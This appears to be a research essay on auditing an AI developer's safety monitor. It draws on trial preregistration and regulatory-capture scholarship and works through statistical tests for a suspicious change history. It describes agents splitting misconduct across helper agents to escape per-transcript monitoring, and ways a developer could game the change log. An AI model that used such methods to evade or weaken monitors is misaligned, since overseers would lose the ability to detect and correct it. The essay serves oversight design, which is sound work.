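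|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | – |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | 150 days |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | – |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5, online | None |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2, online | None |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the plan with the article, a comparison that had taken the team one to seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", but CONSORT does not forbid changes. They also said they relied mainly on a trial's protocol, the detailed plan behind the registry entry. None of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. A developer could similarly avoid scrutiny by claiming that the real settings were in an internal document, not the published baseline. To prevent this, the baseline should state which document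 takes precedence.

Goldacre and colleagues had planned to continue, but gave up because the work was so heavy and the journals rejected most of their letters. The systematic review found no other project before 2020 that had tried to correct published discrepancies. It mentions a later trial in which researchers sent registry information to journals' peer reviewers and found no effect. *Discrepancy review* tested the feasibility of a more direct approach, in which one peer reviewer is assigned to compare the registration with the manuscript, but did not test whether the approach works.

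This experience is a reason to give one named party the job of comparing an AI monitor's baseline with the running system, and enough time to do it. That party should also be able to publish its findings without the developer's permission. A developer that controlled publication would have a conflict of interest similar to that of the journals, which were judging complaints about their own editing.

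### When a departure improves a study

Counting departures from a preregistered plan treats good and bad ones alike. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) argues that readers should judge each departure by its effect on the severity of the test. The textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* calls a test severe if it is likely to prove a prediction wrong when it is wrong, and right when it is right. On this view, preregistration is valuable because it lets readers see whether researchers made their own test easier to pass. Philosophers are still debating this justification for preregistration, and an August 2026 blog post, *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, argues that the justification should rest on a philosophy of science.

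Lakens lists five reasons for departing from a plan: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, untested assumptions that turn out to be false, and the failure of a supporting hypothesis. The same departure can make a test more or less severe, depending on the reason for it. If the plan has no rule for participants who arrive too drunk to do the task, excluding them would probably make the test more severe, whereas excluding participants because their answers spoil the result makes it less severe.

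A departure can also be worth making if it lowers the test's severity but improves validity, which is how close the conclusion comes to the truth. A weaker test may be more useful if the planned one would answer the wrong question. According to the chapter, researchers should report when, where and why each departure happened, and how it affected the test.

A serious objection to this approach is that if researchers may depart from the plan after seeing the data, nobody can calculate the false-positive rate of the whole procedure, because nobody knows what they would have done with different data. Reporting the planned analysis alongside the new one helps, since readers can see whether the departure changed the answer. In one of the psychology studies, the researchers excluded four participants under an unplanned rule, said so, and reported that including them made no difference.

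### A monitor change that nobody foresaw

A period of monitoring can be seen as a test of the claim that the agents did nothing seriously wrong. The test is severe if the monitor would probably have raised an alert had the claim been false, and would probably not have raised one had it been true. *Preregistration and Transparency* points out that researchers who want to find no effect can reduce a study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real one. A developer that cuts its monitor's sampling rate also reduces the monitor's power, whatever the reason for the cut.

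Suppose the baseline requires the monitor to read each agent's transcript separately. A new release of the monitored model then starts dividing tasks among helper agents. One helper copies a password and another uses it, and neither transcript looks suspicious by itself. The developer wants the monitor to read the helpers' transcripts together.

The change makes the monitor slightly worse at familiar cases because the combined transcripts are longer. On the replay set of 200 recorded cases, it catches 156 (78%) instead of 160 (80%), which puts it just below the detection floor of 80%. But on 100 staged cases in which the misconduct is split between helpers, it catches 70 instead of 20.

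A strict reading of the baseline would forbid the change. If the change is judged by severity, it is worthwhile if more than about 4% of serious misconduct is now split between helpers. The developer cannot measure that share directly, but 4% is low enough to make the change a reasonable bet. The overseer could approve it as a justified departure, and they could then both add split cases to the replay set.

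The developer might instead respond to the same event by exempting helper agents because their transcripts confuse the monitor. That reason could be equally honest and hard to foresee, but misconduct by a helper could then never trigger an alert. The departure would be unjustified even if the developer recorded it perfectly.

How a developer arrives at a change matters too. Suppose a monitor catches 150 of the 200 replay cases, or 75%, and fails. The developer then discovers that some recordings show a broken tool rather than misconduct. If it checks only the 50 missed cases for this error and removes 15, the score rises to 81% and the monitor passes. If it checks all 200 cases by the same rule, it also removes 25 that the monitor caught, and the score is 78%, still a failure. Every deletion was correct, but checking only the misses made the test easier to pass. Someone who has not seen the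 monitor's results should therefore decide which cases to remove.

### Where the comparison with science fails

Holst and colleagues could compare registry entries at the start of each trial, at its completion and at publication. But a monitor runs indefinitely, so there is no natural point at which to compare the plan with the result. The developer and the overseer could create one by registering the configuration before each quarter and comparing it with the running monitor when the quarter ends.

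The main protection a trial plan offers is that researchers commit to it before they see the data. Quarterly registration would not restore that protection, because the staff who set a monitor's threshold for the second quarter would already know which alerts it produced in the first quarter, and might know which of those alerts were inconvenient.

Researchers and developers also usually have opposite incentives. Most researchers hope for a positive result, so Kaplan and Irvin could treat the rise in null results as a possible sign of restraint. A developer generally prefers fewer alerts, so if alerts fell after it registered a baseline, its agents might be behaving better or its monitor might be missing more.

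Trial registries also let outsiders compare a trial's published report with its registered plan without anyone's permission, as the COMPare team did. If a monitor's baseline is partly confidential, only the overseer can make the full comparison.

Drug trials and AI monitoring differ most in what the plan is meant to measure. A drug's composition normally stays the same throughout a trial, so keeping to the plan makes early and late patients comparable. An AI developer, however, may replace the monitored model several times a year, and each new model can make an unchanged monitor less effective without any departure from the plan appearing in the change log. Developers should therefore have to justify keeping the monitor unchanged with new test results each time they replace the model.

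## What economizing, drift and capture each leave in a change history

Trial registries show departures from a plan, but not why people made them. A monitor's change log has the same limitation, where economizing, drift and capture can leave similar entries. Scholars of regulation have worked for decades on the similar problem of how to tell whether an industry has gained control of the agency that regulates it.

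### Capture in the study of regulation

Stigler gave the best-known statement of capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which works mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States tended to allow heavier trucks where railways carried goods over long distances, on which trucks competed less effectively. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

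Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his paper and that his statistics could not rule out an innocent explanation, since sparsely populated states might have had both longer rail journeys and less danger from heavy trucks. The weight limits in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain that way because they depended on whether the truck competed with a railway. Similarly, a cut in monitoring that applies only to the sessions with embarrassing alerts is more suspicious than a general cut that happens to include them.

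Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard of proof. They define capture as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, which the industry brings about through its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

1. give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
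2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This standard requires more than evidence that the industry had a motive or benefited, because coincidence, a mistake or drift within the agency could have the same result. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases, but consider false diagnoses far more common. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting the standard. The Board controlled entry to the US airline industry and, according to Stigler, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since 1938. Even in that case, they say, proof of the industry's intent and action "remains elusive".

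They also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. A weakened monitor will usually still be worth having, so the remedy is to repair it. But it could become worse than no monitor if an outside overseer trusts it enough to give up other checks.

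Stigler focused mainly on industries that obtain rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss describe corrosive capture, in which companies loosen existing rules or weaken their enforcement, and this is closer to what might happen to a monitor. For a monitor, capture also includes a weakening that the developer knowingly keeps, which their definition doesn't cover.

### When the developer runs the monitor

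An industry that wants to capture an agency has to influence people outside its own companies, perhaps with campaign contributions, legal threats or the prospect of a job. An AI developer doesn't need to, because its own engineers can change the monitor's threshold. The change log names whoever approved the change, so the action is easy to prove, but intent is harder to prove because there are no lobbyists to trace and the developer holds most of the relevant messages and budgets.

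The FDA depends partly on the companies it regulates. Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) argues that the fees drug companies have paid for the agency's reviews since a 1992 law expose it to capture, but grants that the law had some benefits. The agency still employs its own reviewers and can refuse to approve a drug. A monitor depends on the developer for its entire budget and every setting. That dependence is a reason for outside checks, but it isn't evidence against a particular change, because it exists whether or not the developer has done anything wrong.

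Engstrom (2013) observes that the usual definition of capture presupposes some idea of the public interest and raises a difficult question about what would otherwise have happened. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the intent of the statutes Congress has passed as a practical substitute for the public interest. For a monitor, the registered baseline can serve the same purpose. An overseer can measure departures from it without defining the ideal monitor, provided that the baseline was reasonable to begin with.

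The overseer's standards may shift. Carpenter and Moss discuss cultural capture, in which regulators gradually come to think like the industry they regulate. An evaluator who works in a developer's offices might adopt its engineers' view of how many false alarms are tolerable, and stop objecting to cuts. A log without objections therefore does not prove that the changes were harmless.

### How a monitor could weaken without anyone intending it

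Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe how safeguards could weaken without anyone intending it. They applied three systems-safety methods, of a kind used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to an imaginary AI developer whose coding agents work on its own software. They based the developer on laws and public documents, mainly those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They had no internal operating data, so their results show possible failures rather than ones that have occurred at a real company.

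Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for finding gaps in an organization's plans. For every control, the analyst asks who operates it and how that person learns whether it is working. The public documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls, but much less detailed about who maintains the policies behind them. They named nobody to update the policy on access to sensitive resources, assess catastrophic risk, pause or restrict a model, or report incidents to the regulator. They also didn't name anyone who writes the rules that several technical controls enforce, such as which commands an agent may run without human approval. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so without a policy owner nobody is responsible for noticing the combined effect of many changes.

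These owners may exist inside real companies. However, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, outsiders still cannot tell who is responsible for assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, even though California's SB 53 requires that assessment.

STECA also revealed an imbalance of authority. An executive safety officer can approve a temporary deployment before a full audit, but the documents give nobody the matching power to withdraw it. Carlucci and colleagues' list of controls somewhat narrows this gap by letting the same officer restrict deployment as part of decisions about scaling. The documents still assign nobody to act if confidence in a deployed model suddenly falls. Similarly, if one manager can approve a cut in a monitor's sampling and nobody is responsible for ending it, the cut may last for years even though no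 one would oppose reversing it.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines when a control action, or the lack of one, becomes dangerous. In one example, the safety team shuts down an agent only after it has done damage, because the warning was delayed or the approval procedure took too long. In other scenarios, staff who see many false alarms stop reacting to real ones, or a manager knows the safe course but avoids it because of the personal or organizational consequences. The manager's behaviour is close to capture, although nobody in that scenario sets out to weaken the safeguards.

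The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to study how normal variation in several activities can combine to cause harm even if nothing has failed. Carlucci and colleagues used it to describe "correlated control drift", in which staff, over weeks and months, grant more exceptions to permissions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught real misconduct. The amount of code to review grows while the review requirements stay the same, and nobody updates the agent's instructions after a model upgrade. Each decision makes sense by itself, but staff make them under the same pressures, such as productivity and alert fatigue, so they all reduce the margin of safety.

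FRAM produced three other patterns. A new model can suddenly make a monitor outdated. Code written by agents can gradually become the standard by which reviewers judge later code. And reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its work may only confirm the agent's stated intent.

If this account is right, an unbroken run of loosening changes is weak evidence of capture, because drift would produce one too. Some drift would never reach the change log. If the workload doubles while the review requirement stays the same, there is no change to record. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers regularly disclose operating figures, such as monitoring coverage, reviewers' workload and the number and age of exceptions, with full details for an auditor and a redacted version for the public. Those figures could reveal drift that does not appear in the log.

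The study cannot show how common drift is. It states that other analysts could reasonably have built a different model from the same documents, and language models suggested some of its scenarios. FRAM also assumes that people are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it can show that honest staff could weaken a monitor, but not that they are the most likely explanation when a real monitor weakens.

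### What each explanation predicts

Changes due to economizing should track the cost of monitoring, changes due to drift should track the daily convenience of the staff, and changes due to capture should track how much it would hurt the developer if someone found out. The predictions in the table are inferred from these definitions, and nobody has tested them on the history of a real monitor.

| Sign | Economizing | Drift | Capture |
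|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Loosening where it saves money; tightening that costs nothing goes ahead | Mostly loosening, in small steps or by neglect | Loosening where alerts are costly to the developer, perhaps with tightening elsewhere |
| Timing | After price rises, shortages and budget decisions | During routine maintenance, alert backlogs and model upgrades | Before releases, audits and reporting deadlines |
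| Workloads affected | Those that cost most to monitor | Those with tiresome alerts or no clear owner | Those with damaging alerts, even if they are cheap to monitor |
| Size of saving | Large enough to matter to the budget | Small, or nobody has calculated it | Small compared with the detection lost |
| Alternatives refused | Few, if they save as much | None, because nobody looks for any | Those that would save as much but keep the damaging alerts |
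| When money returns | The developer restores the setting or makes a new case | The setting stays until somebody notices | The setting stays and the developer finds a new reason |
| Response to objections | Figures and offers of a cheaper compromise | Surprise, then correction | Delay, shifting reasons or less access for the overseer |

Drift and capture may look identical in the change history until someone objects, but the developer's response can show which one occurred. Once the overseer has shown the developer how far the monitor has weakened, a developer who keeps the setting does so knowingly. The log should therefore record the date of each warning and who received it.

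The alternatives a developer rejected are also informative. Suppose a developer spends $1 million a month on monitoring. Monitoring evaluations costs $100,000 and produces 60% of the serious alerts, while monitoring customer support agents costs $500,000 and produces 5%. The developer could save $100,000 by no longer monitoring evaluations, which would lose 60% of the serious alerts, or by monitoring one-fifth fewer support sessions, which would lose about 1%. A developer that only wanted to save money would choose the second option, unless something other than cost prevented it.

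### Innocent explanations and the records that test them

Every sign of capture can have an innocent cause. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* presents a mathematical model of a regulator that learns about products as it reviews them. In the model, companies that submit more applications can expect faster and more likely approval without having captured the regulator. An overseer that sees a pattern in the developer's favour should therefore look for records that fit one explanation and not another.

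| What looks like capture | Innocent explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every change loosens the monitor | The original settings were needlessly strict | Detection results under the old and new settings; requests for tightening that managers rejected |
| A cut comes just before a release | Release testing needs the computing power | Logs of computing jobs; date of the first request |
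| The cut falls on the workload with the most alerts | Most of those alerts are false | Reviewers' verdicts and monitoring costs for every workload |
| The saving is tiny | The team's forecast was wrong | The forecast, and the bills before and after |
| The developer refuses a cheaper alternative | It would take months to build, or a contract forbids it | An engineering estimate from that time; the contract |
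| The setting stays low after the budget recovers | Traffic has grown, so the old setting now costs more | Cost per session and total traffic |
| The developer rejects an objection | The objection rests on a mistake | The written exchange and later test results |

Most of these records belong to the developer, which could share the ones that help its case and withhold the rest. The overseer should agree with the developer in advance on which records it can see, and request the same kind every time. If the developer shares its computing logs when they support its explanation but calls them confidential when they might not, the refusal is some evidence against that explanation, though a security restriction could also be the reason.

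A developer that knows what the overseer is looking for could also imitate economizing. It could easily wait for the annual budget round to make a cut, or attach a plausible forecast to it. Restoring the setting when money returns, or accepting an alternative that saves as much and keeps the damaging alerts, is much harder to fake because the developer would have to give up the weaker monitoring it wanted. An overseer should give these two signs more weight than the tone of the developer's explanations. How many suspicious changes it takes to rule out chance is a separate, statistical question.

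People at the same developer may also support a change for different reasons. A finance team might propose a cut in monitoring to save money, while a product manager supports it because alerts have been delaying a launch. The log should record each person's reasons separately if they differ, because a single agreed justification would probably include only the savings.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer halves its sampling rate ten days before it releases a model and blames a shortage of computing power. The timing fits capture, but also a heavy load of release tests, and one cut is not a pattern. The overseer could check whether other work was also cut and whether the rate recovered after the release. If the same cut precedes three releases and lasts long after the tests finish each time, capture becomes the more convincing explanation. By then, the first model may have been in use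 for a year. The overseer should therefore respond to the first cut immediately by asking the developer to run the monitor on the skipped sessions before release, which requires no judgment about motive.

A real budget crisis can be just as ambiguous. A developer might spend $500 million a month on computing, including $5 million on monitoring. If its income collapses and it cuts the monitoring budget by 40% but spares every other team, the crisis explains why it needed to save money but not why all the savings came from monitoring. The $2 million saved is only 0.4% of the total, too little to relieve a serious crisis, and the other teams could have saved the same amount by cutting their spending by about 0.4%. There may be a good reason for sparing them, such as cuts they took the previous quarter or long contracts that fixed their costs. Company-wide budgets from several quarters would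 help check both explanations.

If neither explanation holds, the developer may care more about its products than about monitoring. This could be called economizing or capture, because a company can keep a cut purely to save money while knowing that the overseer will learn less. In practice, the dispute doesn't have to be settled first. If the chance of an alert falls below the agreed minimum, the developer must restore the monitor whatever the reason for the cut.

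If a baseline was weak from the start, the change history could still show only improvements. Suppose a developer monitors every session until November, cuts the rate to 30% in December, and registers 30% as its baseline in January. If it raises the rate to 40% in June and 50% the following January, the log will show only increases, although the developer still monitors half the share of sessions it did before the cut. Comparing later settings with the baseline cannot reveal this problem, just as a statute's intent is a poor guide to the public interest if the industry helped to write it. Stigler's theory fits this case better than the idea of a gradual shift, because he thought industries often shaped regulation from the beginning.

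The overseer should judge the first baseline against outside evidence. The developer should disclose its settings for the previous 12 months, the drafts it considered and any objections to them. The overseer could compare these with the monitor's stated purpose, test results and, where the systems are similar, other developers' practices. A low initial rate may still be justified, since a new monitor can raise so many false alarms that full coverage would overwhelm its reviewers. In that case, the baseline should have an expiry date.

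The hardest case is a developer that never meant harm but refuses to restore a setting. In March it shortens the monitor's context limit because computing power is scarce. The shortage ends in June. In July the overseer shows that the monitor's detection rate on the replay set has fallen from 82% to 70%, below the agreed floor of 80%. The developer replies that there have been no incidents and leaves the limit where it is. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence, because the monitor now misses more.

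The March decision was economizing. If the developer understood the July results and kept the setting anyway, its conduct from then on can fairly be called capture, but that does not make the original cut dishonest. The developer might have a legitimate reason for delay, such as other software that now depends on the new limit. It should then give a date for the repair and add some other protection in the meantime. If it disputes the results, the two parties can rerun both context limits on an agreed set of cases. Refusing to take whichever of these steps applies would be much stronger evidence of capture than the original cut.

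### Whether intent matters

Carpenter and Moss have good reason to insist on intent, because without it "capture" would cover accidents and honest disagreements, and people would use the word too freely. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022) argues that parties who don't get their way in a regulatory process are more likely to call it captured. In its data on 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents, interest groups in the same process disagreed about whether it was captured, even when they had the same definition. An overseer that has just lost an argument about a sampling rate could have the same bias.

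Knowing the developer's intent also helps predict what it will do next. A developer that made a mistake will probably welcome a better procedure, whereas one that wanted fewer alerts may look for another way to weaken the monitor where the overseer cannot see. Accusations can do harm too, because engineers who fear that every loosening change will count as evidence against them may write vaguer justifications or avoid useful experiments.

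However, a missed incident does the same damage whatever the motive. The developer holds most of the evidence about its own intentions, so requiring proof of intent would favour companies that keep few records. Organizations also make decisions through many people, none of whom may have intended the overall result. In Carlucci and colleagues' account of drift, safeguards weaken without any bad intent. Carpenter and Moss can tolerate some missed cases because they think false accusations are the bigger problem in their field. That balance may not suit AI monitoring, where the party under suspicion also controls the evidence and a single missed case could be very serious.

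The disagreement matters less if different consequences require different evidence. If a valid test shows that the monitor scored below the detection floor, the developer has to repair it without anyone having to establish a motive. The repair should not count as an admission of wrongdoing, because that would give the developer a reason to contest every test.

Sanctions such as fines or public findings of bad faith should require evidence that the developer either meant to escape oversight or knew about the weakness and kept it. Knowledge is usually easier to prove than intent, because a dated warning and a written refusal may be enough. The overseer can supply that evidence, but someone else should decide on the sanction, since the overseer may have been a party to the dispute.

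In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter write that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", and an overseer can likewise adjust its trust by degrees. A developer that repeatedly lets its monitor weaken by accident may be honest, but its assurances deserve less weight, and the pattern would justify more frequent tests. A developer that conceals a cut gives the overseer reason to doubt its other statements, including those about systems the overseer has never examined.

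## Testing a change history for a pattern

A run of suspicious changes to a monitor might be a coincidence. An outside overseer can calculate how often chance alone would produce such a run, but first it has to decide what an ordinary change history looks like. The log below and all other figures about its developer are invented.

### Ten changes in one year

The developer released four models during the year, on March 1, June 15, September 14 and December 7. The overseer treats the nine days before each release as a pre-release period, for a total of 36 days, or about 10% of the year. The last column gives the chance that the monitor raises an alert on a session with serious misconduct. That chance was 71% at the start of the year.

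| Date | Change | Direction | Pre-release | Chance of an alert afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Lower sampling of customer support sessions | Loosening | No | 70% |
| February 24 | Higher threshold for evaluations | Loosening | Yes | 68% |
| March 30 | Shorter context limit | Loosening | No | 65% |
| May 11 | Less reasoning effort on short sessions | Loosening | No | 64% |
| June 9 | Lower sampling of training runs | Loosening | Yes | 61% |
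| July 6 | Two new examples in the monitoring prompt | Tightening | No | 62% |
| August 17 | Cheaper model for low-risk sessions | Loosening | No | 61% |
| September 8 | Stricter false-alarm filter | Loosening | Yes | 59% |
| October 19 | Smaller compute budget per session | Loosening | No | 58% |
| December 1 | Lower sampling of evaluations | Loosening | Yes | 56% |

Nine of the ten changes loosened the monitor, and four of those nine fell in pre-release periods. If the agreed minimum chance of an alert is 55%, the developer does not yet have to repair anything, so the overseer can rely only on the pattern.

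### Direction

If loosening and tightening were equally likely, all 1,024 sequences of ten changes would have the same probability. Ten of them contain exactly nine loosenings and one contains ten, so the chance of nine or more is 11/1,024, or 0.011. Researchers often treat a result below 0.05 as too unlikely to attribute to chance.

Equal odds are a poor assumption, however, because monitoring costs money and honest developers economize. If ordinary cost pressure makes 70% of changes loosening, the calculation becomes:

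chance of exactly nine = 10 × 0.7^9 × 0.3 = 0.121

chance of ten = 0.7^10 = 0.028

The total is 0.15, so about one honest developer in seven would have a log at least this lopsided. With a comparison rate of 60%, the total would be 0.046. Whether these ten entries look alarming therefore depends on the comparison rate.

The same problem arose in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a case about alleged discrimination against Black teachers in Missouri. The district had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were Black. In the city of St. Louis and the surrounding county, 15.4% of teachers were Black, so about 62 Black hires would be expected. The shortfall was more than six standard deviations, a measure of how much a result normally varies by chance. The district wanted to leave out the city, which had a policy of trying to keep its teaching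 staff half Black. Leaving it out lowered the comparison rate to 5.7%, the expected number to 23, and the shortfall to less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back to the trial court to determine the right comparison.

For a monitor, the comparison rate could come from changes to the developer's other systems, such as software testing, backups and customer support tools. These systems face the same budget pressure but do not produce alerts about the developer's models. If 140 of 200 changes to them in the same year reduced the service to save resources, the rate is 70%. A sample of that size only narrows the true rate to roughly 63% to 76%, so the probability for the invented log could be between 0.07 and 0.27.

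The developer might prefer a comparison with a department under orders to cut costs, and the overseer a comparison with one whose budget is growing. They should therefore agree on the list of systems before either has seen the figures. They should also use more than one year of data, because a single year may be unusual. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes an English hospital trust that had 37 cases of a dangerous infection one year and 23 the next. The government based the trust's reduction targets on the year with 23. The trust then had 40, 41 and 38 cases, and missed its target in three of the next four years, partly because its starting point had been unusually low.

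The overseer could also compare the changes that managers approved with those that staff requested. Gastwirth (1981) explains in *Estimating the demographic mix* that US courts accepted two similar methods in hiring cases. One compared the success rates of minority and majority applicants, and the other compared an employer's staff with the local labour force. The two methods could give conflicting results.

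The two comparisons could also conflict here. If staff had made 12 requests to loosen the monitor and 8 to tighten it, managers would have approved 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8. If the ten approvals were a random draw from the 20 requests, the chance of nine or more loosenings would be 0.01. The log would then look ordinary compared with the developer's other systems but unusual compared with its own staff's requests. The reason might still be innocent; for example, the refused tightenings might have been too expensive. If the log includes rejected requests, the overseer could use this comparison to decide which refusals to ask about.

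### Timing

If the dates of the nine loosenings were random, each would have a 10% chance of falling in a pre-release period. The chances of zero, one, two and three loosenings in those periods are 0.387, 0.387, 0.172 and 0.045, which add up to 0.992, so the chance of four or more is 0.008.

Financial economists have used suspicious dates as evidence before. A stock option lets an executive buy shares at a set price, usually the market price on the day of the award, so an award is worth more if the price is low that day. Lie (2005), in *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards*, found that returns on companies' shares were abnormally low before unscheduled awards and abnormally high afterwards. The pattern suggested that companies had chosen some of the dates retroactively, but it could not show which companies had done so. *Just Lucky?*, which proposes a test for individual companies, reports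 that the Wall Street Journal's method of calculating the odds of random award dates had a flaw that could distort the result.

The main difficulty with a monitor is that engineers change many things before a release. They fix faults, move computing power between teams and meet deadlines, so a cluster of monitor changes could simply reflect a busy week.

Hospitals have a similar problem when they investigate nurses after a series of deaths. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes a hospital where most recorded deaths happened in the morning, when most nurses were on duty. Most full-time, fully qualified nurses there would therefore see more deaths during their shifts than outside them, without having harmed anyone.

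The overseer can correct for busy periods by using the share of changes to other systems that fell in pre-release periods, instead of the share of days. If 40 of the 200 changes to other systems fell in those periods, the comparison rate is 20%, and the chance of four or more among nine loosenings rises from 0.008 to 0.086. If the share were 30%, the chance would be 0.27. The comparison should leave out the developer's other safety systems. Otherwise, if a developer weakened all its safety checks before each release, the cuts to its monitor would look normal.

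General activity before a release can explain the number of changes, but it does not obviously explain why those changes would reduce detection the most. The nine loosenings in the log reduced detection by 16 percentage points in total, and the four made before releases account for 9 of those points. Of the 126 ways to choose four changes from the nine, 17 give a loss of 9 points or more. A random choice of four would therefore give a loss that large with probability 17/126, or 0.13, so the sizes of the changes add little to the suspicion.

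### Combining the signs

These probabilities describe how often an ordinary developer would produce such a log, not the chance that the developer is innocent. Green and colleagues illustrate the difference by noting that nearly every dog has four legs, but most four-legged animals are not dogs.

It is also wrong to multiply the probabilities together. At the trial of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, a witness multiplied the results from three hospitals and arrived at 1 in 342 million. Green and colleagues report that the true figure may have been as high as 1 in 25, after corrections for this error, biased data and an unrealistic model. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010, seven years after her first conviction. Multiplication exaggerates the evidence because every extra test shrinks the product, even if its result is unremarkable. For the invented log, 0.15 × 0.086 gives 0.013. A standard correction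 for two independent tests, Fisher's method, uses the product *k* as follows:

combined probability = *k* × (1 − ln *k*) = 0.013 × 5.3 = 0.07

The overseer needs Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of capture. The rule starts with a prior, the probability of capture before anyone looks at the log, and adjusts it by a likelihood ratio for each sign. The ratio is the probability of the sign if capture has occurred, divided by its probability otherwise.

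Suppose 90% of a captured developer's changes are loosening, compared with 70% of an ordinary developer's. The probability that exactly nine of ten changes are loosening is then 0.387 for the captured developer and 0.121 for the ordinary one, a ratio of about 3. If a captured developer makes half its loosening changes before releases, compared with 20% for an ordinary developer, the probabilities that exactly four of the nine came before releases are 0.246 and 0.066, a ratio of about 4. Suppose the developer also refused a cut that would have saved as much money with less loss of detection. The overseer judges this refusal twice as likely if the developer is captured.

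With a prior of 5%, the odds of capture start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If the signs are independent, the rest is multiplication:

combined ratio = 3 × 4 × 2 = 24

odds of capture = 24 to 19

probability of capture = 24 / (24 + 19) = 56%

It is doubtful that the two signs are independent, because a shortage of computing power before each release would cause an honest developer both to loosen its monitor repeatedly and to do so at suspicious times. Suppose the timing sign appears in 40% of captured developers and 10% of ordinary ones, which gives the ratio of 4. Among ordinary developers whose changes nearly all loosen the monitor, it might appear in 30%. If the figure for captured developers stays at 40%, the timing ratio falls to 1.33, the combined ratio to 8 and the probability of capture to 30%.

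Drift also weakens the evidence. If half of the uncaptured developers are drifting, and 90% of their changes loosen the monitor, the ratio for direction falls from about 3 to 1.5. The table shows how much each assumption changes the result when the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Combined ratio | Probability of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 24 | 56% |
| Prior of 1% | 24 | 20% |
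| Prior of 20% | 24 | 86% |
| Half of uncaptured developers are drifting | 12 | 39% |
| 30% of ordinary changes fall before releases | 8.4 | 31% |
| Direction and timing partly share a cause | 8 | 30% |
| All three signs have one cause, so only the strongest counts | 4 | 17% |

The likelihood ratios are judgements, because nobody has a collection of monitors known to be captured in which to count how often each sign appears. The prior is also a judgement, with no survey behind it. The calculation is still useful because a developer that objects to the 56% has to tell the overseer which figure it considers wrong, and other records may help settle that figure.

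### Short logs

If a log contains only four changes and all of them loosen the monitor, the probability of that result is 0.0625 even when loosening and tightening are equally likely, so no result can fall below 0.05. If the comparison rate of loosening is 70%, the probability is 0.24. The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted that an employer may answer a statistical case against it by showing that it made too few decisions to support the inference.

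Ten changes are not much better. At a comparison rate of 70%, only a log with ten loosenings out of ten would have a p-value below 0.05. A captured developer, 90% of whose changes are loosenings, would produce such a log with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, so the test would miss nearly two-thirds of captured developers. With 30 changes, which would take three years to accumulate at ten a year, 26 or more loosenings would be enough, and the test would catch 82% of captured developers.

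The overseer could get more data by pooling several developers' logs, but it would learn about the group rather than any one developer, as in the research on stock options. The overseer will usually do better to examine individual changes closely.

### Gaming the log

A developer that knows the test can change the count without changing the monitor's overall strength. If it adds four trivial tightenings, such as a slightly clearer sentence in the prompt, nine of the 14 changes in the log are loosenings. If loosenings and tightenings are equally likely, the probability of at least nine loosenings rises from 0.011 to 0.21. The developer could also bundle the four pre-release cuts into a single entry. One of six loosenings would then fall before a release, which has a probability of 0.47 if the dates are random.

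An honest developer can hurt itself in the same way. If it applies one pre-release cut to four workloads and logs the cut separately for each one, it appears to have made four suspicious decisions.

The overseer can reduce these problems by weighting each change by its measured loss of detection. The four trivial tightenings would then add almost nothing, and the bundled entry would still account for 9 of the 16 points. But weighting depends on good measurements. On a replay set of 200 cases, one percentage point of detection is only two cases, so the developer and the overseer should treat very small differences as zero. They should also agree to count changes with the same cause as one decision, however many entries the developer makes.

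Whoever labels the changes can bias the result too. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which forensic pathologists were more or less likely to call a child's death a homicide depending on what the researchers had told them about the child's race and carer. Commentators disagree about whether the pathologists were wrong to consider this information. The solution for a monitor is simply to hide each change's date from the person who decides whether the change is loosening.

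### Repeated looks

An overseer that checks seven independent signs has the same problem as a researcher with several outcomes to choose from. If each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 30%. If the overseer checks a single sign in a new batch of changes every quarter for five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

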